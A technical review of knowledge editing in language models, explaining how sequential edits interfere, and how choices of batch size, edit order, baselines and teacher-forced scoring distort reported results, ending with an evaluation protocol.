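# Measuring interference among many knowledge edits, and how reported editing results mislead

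## What a knowledge edit changes, and how one edit can disturb another

Knowledge editing means changing single facts inside a trained language model without retraining it. A language model learns facts from its training text and stores them in its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Some of those facts are wrong, and others go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that may still give a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK. Retraining a model to correct one fact is far too expensive. An edit is meant to make the correction by adjusting a small part of the weights or by attaching a small extra component to the model.

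A single edit usually works well, but hundreds or thousands of edits to one model can interfere. One edit can change another edit, a fact nobody meant to touch, or a general skill such as reading comprehension.

Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "Gazi University has its headquarters in Ankara", the subject is "Gazi University", the relation is "has its headquarters in" and the object is "Ankara". An edit keeps the subject and the relation but replaces the object, for example with "Glasgow". If the edit works, the model completes the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with "Glasgow". Such an edit applies in only one direction, so editing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Changing both takes two edits.

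### The families of methods

The oldest approach is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new statement and tends to overfit. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The new answer became more probable than the old one in every case, but the model then got nearly 90% of the questions about related subjects wrong. Capping the size of the weight change protected the related subjects much better, but the new answer was then more probable than the old one on fewer than half of the reworded prompts.

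Locate-then-edit methods first find which part of the network supplies a fact, then compute a weight change from a formula. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. These states clustered in feed-forward modules (the parts of each layer that process one token, or word piece, at a time) in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. Their method, ROME, writes one fact into one such module. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), computes one joint update for thousands of facts and spreads it over several layers (six in GPT-J). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection that keeps the update out of directions used by a sample of facts that should be preserved.

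Other researchers train a separate network to produce the update. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, uses small networks to turn the gradient from fine-tuning on the new fact into a more targeted weight change. Such networks are trained on one fixed version of the model. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* that they tend to fail after about 100 edits, when the model has moved away from that version. Their own method, RLEdit, trains the update network by reinforcement learning over whole sequences of edits, with a penalty for losing the most recent ones.

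The last family leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a memory. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) keeps a list of stored internal states, each with a replacement output and a radius. When a new input falls within a stored state's radius, that state's replacement is used instead of the layer's own output. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) writes edits into a copy of one weight matrix and uses a router to choose between the copy and the original.

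When edits are stored in an added memory, they can interfere through the lookup instead of the weights. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that a larger radius makes an edit more general but also applies it to more unrelated inputs. In tests by Wang and colleagues with 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE left unrelated answers fully intact and scored 0.93 out of 1 on the edit prompts, but only 0.08 on reworded ones. Researchers are still working on this matching step. *HoReN* (2026), for example, compares stored and incoming states by direction and ignores their length.

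### Two datasets and three scores

ZsRE, one of the two datasets that most editing papers use, consists of question-answer pairs with true answers. One record pairs the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with the answer 1958. The record also includes a rewording of the question ("What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?") and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended.

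Meng and colleagues built CounterFact alongside ROME because the edits in existing tests often introduced statements that were already likely under the model. Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records instead introduces a false statement that starts with a low probability compared with the truth. The Gazi University edit comes from one of these records, which also contains two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighbourhood prompts. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects that share the relation and the original answer, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society, which the edited model should still place in Ankara.

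Papers report three basic scores on these records.

- Edit success is how often the model gives the new answer on the edit prompt. Papers also call it efficacy or reliability.
- Generalization is how often the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded.
- Locality, also called specificity, is how far the model's behaviour on facts outside the edit stays unchanged.

Papers can use the same metric name for different tests. On ZsRE, papers check whether the right answer's tokens are the model's top choices, often under teacher forcing, where the tester supplies the correct preceding tokens. On CounterFact, the usual test compares two probabilities, and an edit passes if the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara", even if it would write neither. A model with no sensible preference between the two scores about 50% on this test, so an edit success score near 50% does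 not mean that half the edits survived. After 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J, applied one after another, Meng and colleagues measured 50.2% for edit success, 50.4% for generalization and 50.2% for locality.

Locality scores depend heavily on which outside facts the tester picks. ZsRE's unrelated questions come from a huge pool of possible facts, and Meng and colleagues found them insensitive to damage. On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, editing with MEND lowered locality from 24.2% to 24.1% on ZsRE, but from 78.1% to 37.9% on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts.

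A second weakness of ZsRE is its question format. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited facts as questions, then tested them as sentences to complete, such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is". In about 70% of the cases where the edit had worked for the question, the model failed to complete the sentence with the new answer.

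### Interference in the simplest memory

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat a weight matrix $W$ inside a feed-forward module as a linear associative memory, an idea that goes back to Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. The matrix receives a key $k$, a list of numbers that encodes the subject, and returns a value $Wk$, which encodes what the model recalls about that subject. *TANSAR* (2026) notes that such a memory recalls perfectly when all keys have unit length and are at right angles to one another. Otherwise the stored items interfere with each other, which is how an edit to Gazi University can change what the model recalls about the Turkish Red Crescent.

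Suppose an editor wants key $k_1$ to return a new value $v_1$. The smallest change to $W$ that does this is a rank-one update, a matrix built from a single pair of vectors:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1\cdot k_1}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_1$ makes the denominator cancel and gives exactly $v_1$, as intended. Multiplying it by some other key $k_2$ gives the old output plus a shift:

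$$\hat W k_2 - W k_2 = (v_1 - Wk_1)\,\frac{k_1\cdot k_2}{k_1\cdot k_1}.$$

The bracket is the change that the editor requested for $k_1$. The edit also adds a scaled copy of that change to the output for $k_2$, and the scale depends only on how much the two keys overlap. For keys of unit length, the scale is the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.1, the output for $k_2$ moves by 10% of the requested change. If the keys for Gazi University and the Turkish Red Crescent had a cosine of 0.6, the output for the Red Crescent would move by 60% of the change meant to shift Gazi University from Ankara towards Glasgow.

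In this model, each update makes the newest fact exact, regardless of earlier edits, but shifts every earlier edit whose key overlaps with the new one. A tester who checks each edit only right after making it will therefore always record 100% edit success, even as the older edits decay.

Now let $n$ edits go in, each requesting a change of length $r$, and each with a key at cosine $c$ to some bystander key. The bystander's total shift is the sum of $n$ vectors of length $cr$. If those vectors point in random, independent directions, the cross terms in the squared length average out to zero. The squared length is then about $nc^2r^2$, and the shift grows as $cr\sqrt n$. If they all point the same way, nothing cancels and the shift is $crn$. In multiples of $r$, the change requested by one edit:

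| Edits | Cosine 0.1, random | Cosine 0.1, aligned | Cosine 0.6, random | Cosine 0.6, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 100 | 19 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 60 | 6,000 |

At a cosine of 0.1, 100 random edits move the bystander as far as one deliberate edit to it would, and only 10 aligned edits are needed to move it that far. The aligned columns are an upper bound because, when edits overlap strongly and all push the same way, the earlier edits would already make part of the change that the later ones need, so the later changes would be smaller than $r$.

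Some evidence suggests that real edits are closer to the aligned case. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that early edits touched varied coordinates, while later ones kept reusing a small, stable subset and their updates pointed mostly the same way. This overlap faded only slowly as the distance between edits in the sequence grew. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the linear law as a worst case, assuming that the main directions of the model's internal states stay fixed. However, measurements on several models showed these directions drifting quickly under sequential editing, so the damage involves more than shifts adding up along fixed axes.

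One result suggests that similar facts may not interfere much more than dissimilar ones. Meng and colleagues mixed facts from two relations in a single MEMIT batch, expecting that variety might matter. For up to 700 facts, the mixtures scored close to the average of the two relations edited separately. If similar facts interfered much more, the mixtures should probably have scored higher. But this was one joint update, which can account for all its keys at once, so the result is weak evidence about edits made one by one.

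### How ROME and MEMIT reduce the overlap

All of this is a toy model. A real network passes the shifted output through many further nonlinear layers, and an answer flips only when the shift is large enough to overcome the model's preference for the old one. ROME and MEMIT also do better than the plain rank-one update, because they weight keys by a covariance matrix. (Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, print the unweighted formula as ROME's and describe MEMIT as having no term for preserving other knowledge. The original papers show otherwise on both points.)

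Let $C$ be the sum of $kk^\top$ over a large sample of keys from ordinary text. It records which directions keys in general use heavily. ROME puts its inverse into the update, so that the scale of the shift on $k_2$ becomes

$$\frac{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_1}.$$

Directions that many keys share now count for less. Suppose two unit keys have cosine 0.6, their overlap lies entirely along one common direction, and keys in general carry ten times as much weight along that direction as along any other. The numerator falls from 0.6 to 0.06 and the denominator from 1 to 0.46, so the shift drops from 60% of the requested change to 13%. According to *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), the shift would be zero only if the two keys were at right angles after this reweighting; otherwise, the edit must have some side effects.

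ROME insists that the new fact come out exactly. MEMIT relaxes this, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) singles out as the main one between their objectives: MEMIT balances the error on the new facts against the disturbance to old ones. For a single layer, with update $\Delta$, its objective amounts to

$$\min_\Delta\ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{new}} \lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - v_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_k\lVert \Delta k\rVert^2 .$$

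The first term measures how far the layer misses the new values. The second, the preservation term, measures how far the update moves the outputs for ordinary keys on average. Nobody has a list of the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate this average from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The solution is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\left(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top] + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1},$$

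where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ are the requested changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write many locate-then-edit methods as variants of this one problem.

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily MEMIT penalizes disturbing old knowledge. With one edit, a unit key, and a covariance that is the same in every direction, $\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]=\sigma^2 I$, the edit achieves only $1/(1+\lambda\sigma^2)$ of the requested change, and the shift on any other key shrinks by the same factor. With $\lambda\sigma^2=1$, both are halved. In this case, a larger $\lambda$ improves locality only by making the edit weaker. MEMIT can do better in practice because real keys are unevenly spread, so the update can lie mostly along directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

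Meng and colleagues still found a trade-off when they varied $\lambda$, which they set to 15,000 for GPT-J. As $\lambda$ increased, locality and fluency rose steadily, while edit success and generalization fell. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of the three basic scores, peaked when $\lambda$ was around 10,000. MEMIT's locality score therefore depends partly on $\lambda$, and means little without the corresponding edit success score.

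The preservation term also has a gap because it protects an average over ordinary text and gives no special protection to any particular fact, including facts the editor inserted earlier. MEMIT's original derivation deals with one large batch. For a sequence of batches, Fang and colleagues include a further term in the solution, $K_pK_p^\top$, built from the keys of all previous edits. Two experiments that both report "MEMIT" could differ in whether they include this term, which directly affects how well earlier edits survive.

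### Four things an edit can damage

An edit can damage earlier edits, unedited facts, general ability, and the model's capacity to take further edits. These need separate tests, since a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A new edit can damage earlier edits and unedited facts through the same mechanism, overlapping keys, but not necessarily to the same degree. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied ROME repeatedly to a diffusion language model, which does not generate text strictly from left to right. After 100 edits, the model still gave about 99% of the edited facts correctly. Locality fell from 100% after one edit to about 67–68% after ten, and was about 73% after 100. Measuring retention alone would have suggested that the edits did almost no damage. The partial recovery in locality also fits neither of the toy model's growth curves.

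An edit can damage general ability because every token the model processes passes through the edited matrix, whether or not the text has to do with a fact. The basic scores may not show this damage at all. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact statements and measured 99.4% edit success and 77.0% generalization. But a measure of variety in the model's free text, which drops when the text repeats itself, fell from 622 to 294, and they describe the result as complete generation failure.

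The fourth kind of damage is failure of the newest edit, which sometimes happens in real models but cannot happen in the toy model. Gupta and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts. New edits succeeded almost every time until a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the run. Locality declined throughout the edits before that point. At the breaking point, the model lost most of its earlier edits and its ability to do ordinary language tasks, and new edits began to fail. The researchers traced the break to single updates, which they call disabling edits. On average, these left the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did.

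Later edits probably fail in part because of how ROME and MEMIT find the target value $v_1$. They run the rest of the model and adjust this vector until the new answer becomes probable, so if earlier edits have damaged the model, the search uses the damaged model. MEMIT is also vulnerable because it edits several layers in turn, and changing a lower layer alters the keys that reach the layers above it.

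## Designing the test: order, batch size and number of edits

An evaluator first has to decide how the edits go into the model. The same 1,000 edits can go into 1,000 separate copies of a model, into one copy all at once, or into one copy a few at a time. A method that scores well in one of these setups can fail completely in another. Results also depend on the order of the edits, the choice of facts and how many edits the model has received when it is scored.

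### Four ways to make the same 1,000 edits

| Setup | Models tested | Updates to each model | Most edits in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One joint batch | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One-by-one sequence | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequence of batches of 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

In a single-edit test, the evaluator edits a fresh copy of the model, scores it and discards it. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) points out that this makes it easy to trace an outcome to one edit, but that deployed models receive updates continuously. A single-edit test can't detect interference between edits. A joint batch shows how well one update can accommodate many facts, but only the two kinds of sequence show whether later updates damage earlier ones.

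In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested both single edits and sequences of edits on Llama-3-8B. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and edited the model to correct its wrong answers. The edited model wrote its answers freely, and another language model judged them. When each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, ROME corrected 69.1% of the questions, MEMIT 64.9% and FT-M 56.0%. (FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that trains only the parameters that locate-then-edit methods target.) After 1,000 edits made one at a time to the same copy, ROME scored 0.1%, MEMIT 0.0% and FT-M 22.9%. FT-M was the weakest of the three on single edits, but in the sequence it was the only one that still corrected more than a tiny fraction of the questions. The sequence used only questions that all the unedited test models had got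 wrong, which may have made it somewhat harder, but this can hardly explain MEMIT's fall from 65% to zero.

"Sequential editing" can refer to tests of very different lengths. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses the term for 10 edits, citing earlier work that found noticeable decline at about that point. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes 500 randomly drawn edits, made one at a time, as a common configuration. Other tests run to 10,000 edits. A claim that a method is stable under sequential editing therefore means little without the number of edits.

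### Splitting a fixed number of edits into batches

Yang, Sun and colleagues also varied the batch size, using between 100 and 1,000 QAEdit questions on Llama-3-8B. Memory limited FT-M to batches of 80, while MEMIT could take all 1,000 edits at once. MEMIT did best with everything in a single batch, and its score dropped sharply as the batches got smaller. FT-M did best with one edit at a time and got much worse with larger batches. With 1,000 edits, neither reached 30% at any batch size. MEND, which could only handle batches of up to 16, scored zero throughout.

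A comparison at batch size 1 therefore shows FT-M at its best and MEMIT at its worst. Yang, Sun and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that batch size affects the two methods differently because MEMIT works out a target for each fact separately before combining the targets, while FT-M minimizes the total error over a batch and may neglect individual facts.

The formula for MEMIT suggests a further reason: a one-by-one version that keeps no record of earlier keys treats every edit as if it were the first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, proved that a sequence can match the joint batch exactly if it does keep that record. Let $r_j$ be the change that edit $j$ requests, measured from the original weights, and let $\Delta_j$ be the total update after $j$ edits. Start with $A_0=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$, the preservation term from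 MEMIT. For each new edit, compute

$$A_j = A_{j-1}+k_jk_j^\top,\qquad \Delta_j=\Delta_{j-1}+(r_j-\Delta_{j-1}k_j)\,k_j^\top A_j^{-1}.$$

The matrix $A_j$ accumulates the keys of all edits so far, so each update can avoid disturbing those edits. The bracketed term is the part of the requested change that earlier edits haven't made. After any number of steps, $\Delta_j$ equals the solution for one joint batch.

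This equality holds only if the keys and requested changes stay fixed, which means computing them from the original model instead of the edited one. The proof covers one edited layer, or several layers edited independently, but not the usual form of MEMIT, which edits several layers in turn.

Rounding errors matter too. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time to Qwen3-8B, another 8-billion-parameter model. When they kept running sums and recomputed the total update from the original weights at each step, edit success was 91.3%, identical to the joint batch. When they instead updated the previous inverse matrix and the previous weights, it was 81.2%, even though the two procedures are mathematically the same. The gap at 2,000 edits was only 2.3 points, so a shorter test would have made the choice of code look almost harmless. (These scores are not comparable with the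 30% ceiling on QAEdit, because the model, the facts and the scoring rule all differ.)

Liu and colleagues also derived worst-case limits on the size of the edited weights. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if each update ignores earlier ones, but stays constant for the joint solution. This assumes that the keys and requested changes stay bounded, which may not hold as a model approaches collapse. The weights can still grow under a constant limit. In the lowest edited layer of Qwen3-8B, their size (the square root of their summed squares) rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000.

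### Finishing each edit, or cycling through all of them

Fine-tuning also requires choosing whether to return to earlier edits, a choice that batch size alone doesn't determine. Ordinary training goes through the whole dataset several times. Editing studies usually train on one edit until the model has learned it, then move on and never return to it. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the two procedures with one edit per gradient step and the other settings held constant.

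With 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FT-M reached 75.3% edit success when it finished each edit before starting the next, and 99.7% when it cycled through all of them. Cycling raised its success from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B and from 58.7% to 99.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. It also raised AdaLoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, from 3.8% to 90.5% on the Llama model. FT-M's success on earlier groups of edits fell as later ones were added, which suggests that overwriting caused most of the loss. Cycling did not help FT-L, which trains only on the last token of each answer and scored zero on the Llama model both ways.

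These results also complicate the finding that FT-M gets worse with larger batches. When Yang, Tang and colleagues let FT-M cycle through all the edits, larger batches preserved general ability much better, though the edits generalized somewhat less well. "Batch size" here means the number of edits that share one gradient step, and every edit is repeated in the next pass. In the QAEdit experiment, it meant the number of edits made together before the method moved on to the next batch, so two FT-M results reported at batch size 80 can come from quite different experiments.

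A serious objection to cycling as a test of sequential editing is that it revisits every stored edit. It therefore tests whether one model can learn 1,000 facts together, which is closer to a joint batch than to a sequence. In a true stream, the first edit has to last until the thousandth arrives, and nobody can train on the thousandth in advance.

Yang, Tang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive one at a time, and that an operator can add each new edit to a stored set and retrain on the whole set, either immediately or after collecting a small batch. They argue that this takes little compute. In their 3,000-edit benchmark, a tuned version of the method took 0.27 seconds per ZsRE edit on the Llama model. If the time grows in proportion to the number of stored edits, one run over all 3,000 takes about 13.5 minutes. Retraining after every new edit would take about two weeks in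 total, because each run repeats the earlier edits. Retraining after every 100 would take about three and a half hours in total.

The reply works well for an operator who can store old edits and wait for a batch, but less well for one who needs every edit to take effect immediately. If fine-tuning may revisit old edits while MEMIT processes each one only once, comparing them partly measures access to old edits. A better comparison would use MEMIT with all the edits in one joint batch.

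### How the number of edits and the metric change the ranking

In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) tested whether such choices change which editor performs best. They drew 2,048 random examples from each of four datasets and edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in batches of 1 to 2,048 simultaneous edits. Besides MEMIT, they tested LoRA, which like AdaLoRA trains small added matrices, and two editors that don't change the weights. The in-context editor puts all the new facts into the prompt, while the retriever adds only the four closest to the question.

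On ZsRE with GPT-J, the average share of answer tokens that were the model's top choice was:

| Edits in the batch | Retriever | In-context | LoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.763 | 0.726 |
| 16 | 0.735 | 0.764 | 0.756 | 0.728 |
| 64 | 0.733 | 0.771 | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| 2,048 | 0.746 | 0.502 | 0.686 | 0.735 |

LoRA scores highest with one edit, the in-context editor with 16 and 64, and the retriever with 2,048. Some of these leads are only about a point and could be due to chance, but the in-context editor's decline is not. Its facts no longer all fit in the prompt, so many are left out.

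The LoRA results also depend on tuning. Pohl and colleagues chose LoRA's settings using batches of 16 edits. On GPT-2 XL, LoRA's ZsRE score then fell from 0.595 with 16 edits to 0.037 with 64. The drop may be due more to the settings than to LoRA itself. Tuning a new method at the tested number of edits while leaving rival methods at their default settings would create the same kind of gap.

The metric can change how editors rank even when the edits stay the same. With batches of 16 on CounterFact and GPT-J, MEMIT came first of the four editors on the pairwise probability score, which only compares the new answer with the old one. It came last on the share of top-choice tokens, and third when the model had to generate the answer. (The paper's text also places MEMIT last on generated answers, but its results show LoRA lower, at 0.442 against MEMIT's 0.462.) Anyone who chooses the metric after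 seeing the results can therefore often choose which editor ranks first.

### Order, and edits that conflict

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, provide some of the clearest evidence that order matters. They edited Llama-3-8B on five kinds of task in turn, including factual questions, safety and sentiment classification, with 500 examples of each. Changing only the order of the tasks raised AlphaEdit's final score on ZsRE from 0.30 to 0.55, and on a Chinese knowledge dataset from 0.29 to 0.66. (The paper calls this score specificity, but lists locality separately.)

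They chose the better order by measuring how much two tasks restrict each other. For each task, they counted the independent directions in which the weights could change without altering the outputs for a sample of that task's inputs. Suppose one task has 1,000 such directions, another has 800, and 600 leave the outputs of both unchanged. The conflict score is the fraction of the smaller set that is lost, in this case 200 of 800, or 0.25. The chosen order minimizes the sum of these scores between neighbouring tasks.

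Order can also distort a comparison between methods. AnyEdit scored higher than AlphaEdit on ZsRE in both orders, with 0.40 against 0.30 in the default order and 0.71 against 0.55 in the better one. But AlphaEdit in the better order scored higher than AnyEdit in the default order, so the ranking is only meaningful if both methods are given the edits in the same order.

Liang and colleagues tested their own method on seven tasks in 50 random orders and report a range of 0.79 to 0.88 on ZsRE. They label the ranges 95% confidence intervals for the mean, but on three of the seven tasks the upper end exactly equals the score for the best order, so the ranges look more like the spread of individual orders. These experiments shuffle whole tasks, and shuffling similar facts within one dataset may matter less.

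Edits to the same subject can conflict. Because the key encodes the subject, an edit to the headquarters of Gazi University and another to its founding year get nearly the same key. If the keys were identical, a one-by-one rank-one update would replace the first value with the second. A joint least-squares fit, ignoring the preservation term, would produce the average of the two values, which might encode neither fact. A random sample that repeats subjects will therefore show more damage than one that doesn't. To measure interference between distinct facts, an evaluator should allow each subject only once.

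Repeated edits are still worth testing, because real facts change more than once. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, made revising the same fact several times a test of its own. They track the margin

$$m=\log p(\text{new answer})-\log p(\text{old answer}),$$

and count a fallback when a later update pushes $m$ to zero or below. They found that ordinary fine-tuning could teach the new answer while leaving the old one with a high probability, so a fairly small later change could bring it back.

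Their results also show that the type of sequence can greatly affect a comparison. When the task was to add new facts, their method forgot 23.6% of unrelated knowledge, and F-Learning, which suppresses the old fact before teaching the new one, forgot 29.1%. When the task was to revise existing facts repeatedly, the figures were 27.5% and 46.1%. The gap between the methods more than tripled, from 5.5 to 18.6 percentage points.

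*FABLE* (2026) tests another kind of conflict, with 100 hand-built cases in which the model must learn two different descriptions of one subject at the same time. All its scores fell slightly. A conflict test has to specify which outcome counts as correct, because the model succeeds here by keeping both descriptions but succeeds in the test by Nguyen and colleagues by giving up the old answer.

### Samples, baselines and checkpoints

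Even without interference, a small sample gives a noisy score. If half of the edits succeed and each is an independent yes-or-no trial, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 edits, 5 points with 100 and 1.6 points with 1,000. These figures understate the error for sequential edits, because one damaging update can make many edits fail together. A run of 1,000 edits also provides only one observation of whether and when a model collapses.

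In the ROME experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the breaking point varied tenfold between runs, so a single run scored at 500 edits could have fallen before or after it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) averages over three runs, reports standard errors, and gives separate results for joint batches and sequences of smaller batches. Three runs would still be few for estimating a breaking point that varies tenfold.

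Filters also change the sample. Gao and colleagues removed logically invalid edits, along with questions that the unedited model could not answer from its original knowledge. Yang, Sun and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered incorrectly. Both filters are sensible for their purposes, but they produce different samples, so scores on one may not carry over to the other.

The unedited model should go through the same test. In experiments by Pohl and colleagues, unedited GPT-J scored 0.543 on generated answers for RippleEdits, a dataset about the consequences of edits. All four editors scored lower, between 0.475 and 0.537 with batches of 16, partly because some questions check whether the model still knows old facts, and the unedited model passes these by design. Without the unedited baseline, LoRA's 0.537 would look like a moderate success.

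Without a baseline, it is also hard to tell when the damage occurred. In the Qwen3-8B run by Liu and colleagues, locality on CounterFact fell only from 11.3% after 1,000 edits to 8.8% after 10,000, but the published table for that run starts at 1,000 edits. The first 1,000 edits may have done most of the damage, or the unedited model may already have scored low on this strict test, which requires the original answer to be the top choice.

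Reporting scores at several edit counts helps for the same reason. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* tracked several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that all of them eventually declined, but at different points. Testing at a single count can therefore favour a method that breaks just after it. Liu and colleagues saw a version of MEMIT that keeps a record of earlier keys hold up for thousands of edits, then deteriorate sharply at around 6,000, which a test that stopped at 5,000 would have missed.

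### A short protocol

1. State the total number of edits, the number in each update, and whether the model is reset between updates. For fine-tuning, also give the number of edits per gradient step and the number of passes.
2. Give every method the same edits in the same order, with the same access to earlier edits. Where a method supports joint batches, run one for comparison.
3. Publish the sampling rule and every filter, with the number of facts before and after. Use each subject once, unless the test is about conflict. In a conflict test, record which answers should survive.
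4. Repeat the run with several random samples, and separately with several orders of one sample. Show the individual runs, since an average can hide a collapse.
5. Score the unedited model on every prompt and task used for the edited one.
6. Score all the edits made so far at several counts, such as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and the final total. Add counts around any sharp fall.
7. Fix the metric before the run and disclose the exact model version, the edited layers, the settings and the number of edits used to tune them.
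8. For locate-then-edit methods, disclose whether the code keeps earlier keys, whether it computes targets from the original or the edited model, and what numerical precision it uses.

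## Scoring an edit: how teacher forcing and fixed-length answers inflate success

To decide whether an edit worked, most editing papers have relied on teacher forcing, which feeds the correct answer to the model during the test. On CounterFact, many compare two probabilities instead. When Yang, Sun and colleagues scored single edits with teacher forcing in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, average edit success was about 96%. When they let the edited models write their own answers, without limiting them to the target's length, the average fell to between 39% and 56%, depending on the dataset.

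### How teacher forcing works

Suppose an edit should make a model name John Russell Hind as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and that each word of the name is one token. Left to itself, the edited model would answer "Karl Ludwig Harding". A teacher-forced test goes like this:

1. The tester gives the model the question. The model's top choice for the first token is "Karl", which is wrong.
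2. The tester discards "Karl" and puts "John" after the question. The model's top choice for the next token is "Russell", which is right.
3. The tester puts "John Russell" after the question. The model's top choice is "Hind", which is also right.

The model scores 2 out of 3, although it would not have written any part of the right name. The later steps are also easier than the first, because a model may continue "John Russell" with "Hind" if its training text mentioned the astronomer, even if it does not connect him with 14 Irene.

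In practice, the tester appends the whole answer to the question and reads every prediction from a single pass through the model, as Liu, Xu and colleagues describe. Yang and colleagues traced this practice to the ROME code for ZsRE, from which it spread to later methods and to EasyEdit, a widely used toolkit that now also supports free generation.

For a prompt $x$ and a target with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, the teacher-forced token match ratio is

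$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v\, p(v\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})=y_j\right].$$

In free generation, the model predicts token $j$ from its own earlier tokens $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{j-1}$ instead of the correct ones. In the example, it continues from "Karl", and the score is zero.

The formula uses two pieces of information that a real user could not supply: the correct answer tokens before position $j$, and the answer's length $L$, where the sum stops. A model that would write "John Russell Hind" and then add "or Karl Ludwig Harding", or repeat the name endlessly, still gets a full score.

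The content leak affects the score only through partial credit. If an edit counts as successful only when all $L$ tokens are right, teacher forcing gives the same result as letting the model write $L$ tokens by always taking its top choice. When the model's first choice is right, supplying that token changes nothing, because the model would have written it anyway, and the same holds for each later token. An evaluator who has saved the teacher-forced predictions can therefore remove the content leak by rescoring them this way, without running the model again. Removing the length leak takes at least one more prediction, to check whether the model would end its answer after the last target token.

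### The same edits under two kinds of scoring

QAEdit takes its questions from Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). For example, the target answer to a question about whom Grete Stern married is Horacio Coppola. For each question, GPT-4 identified the subject, which locate-then-edit methods need, and wrote a second version of it in different words to test generalization.

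Yang and colleagues edited Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. From QAEdit they used only the questions that the unedited model got wrong, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. They added 10,000 records each from ZsRE and CounterFact. They tested six methods (FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE), though MEND does not run on Llama-3-8b. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

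They then compared the usual scoring with their own protocol, WILD (short for "Without Intervention, Live Decoding"). The two differ in four ways:

| Part of the test | Usual scoring | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | A short instruction, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| Stopping rule | Length of the target | A full stop, line break or end-of-text marker |
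| Metric | Token match ratio | A verdict of right or wrong from GPT-4o-mini |

WILD also allows other metrics, such as an exact match with the target. Averaged over all methods and models, the results were:

| Dataset | Edit success, usual | Edit success, WILD | Generalization, usual | Generalization, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
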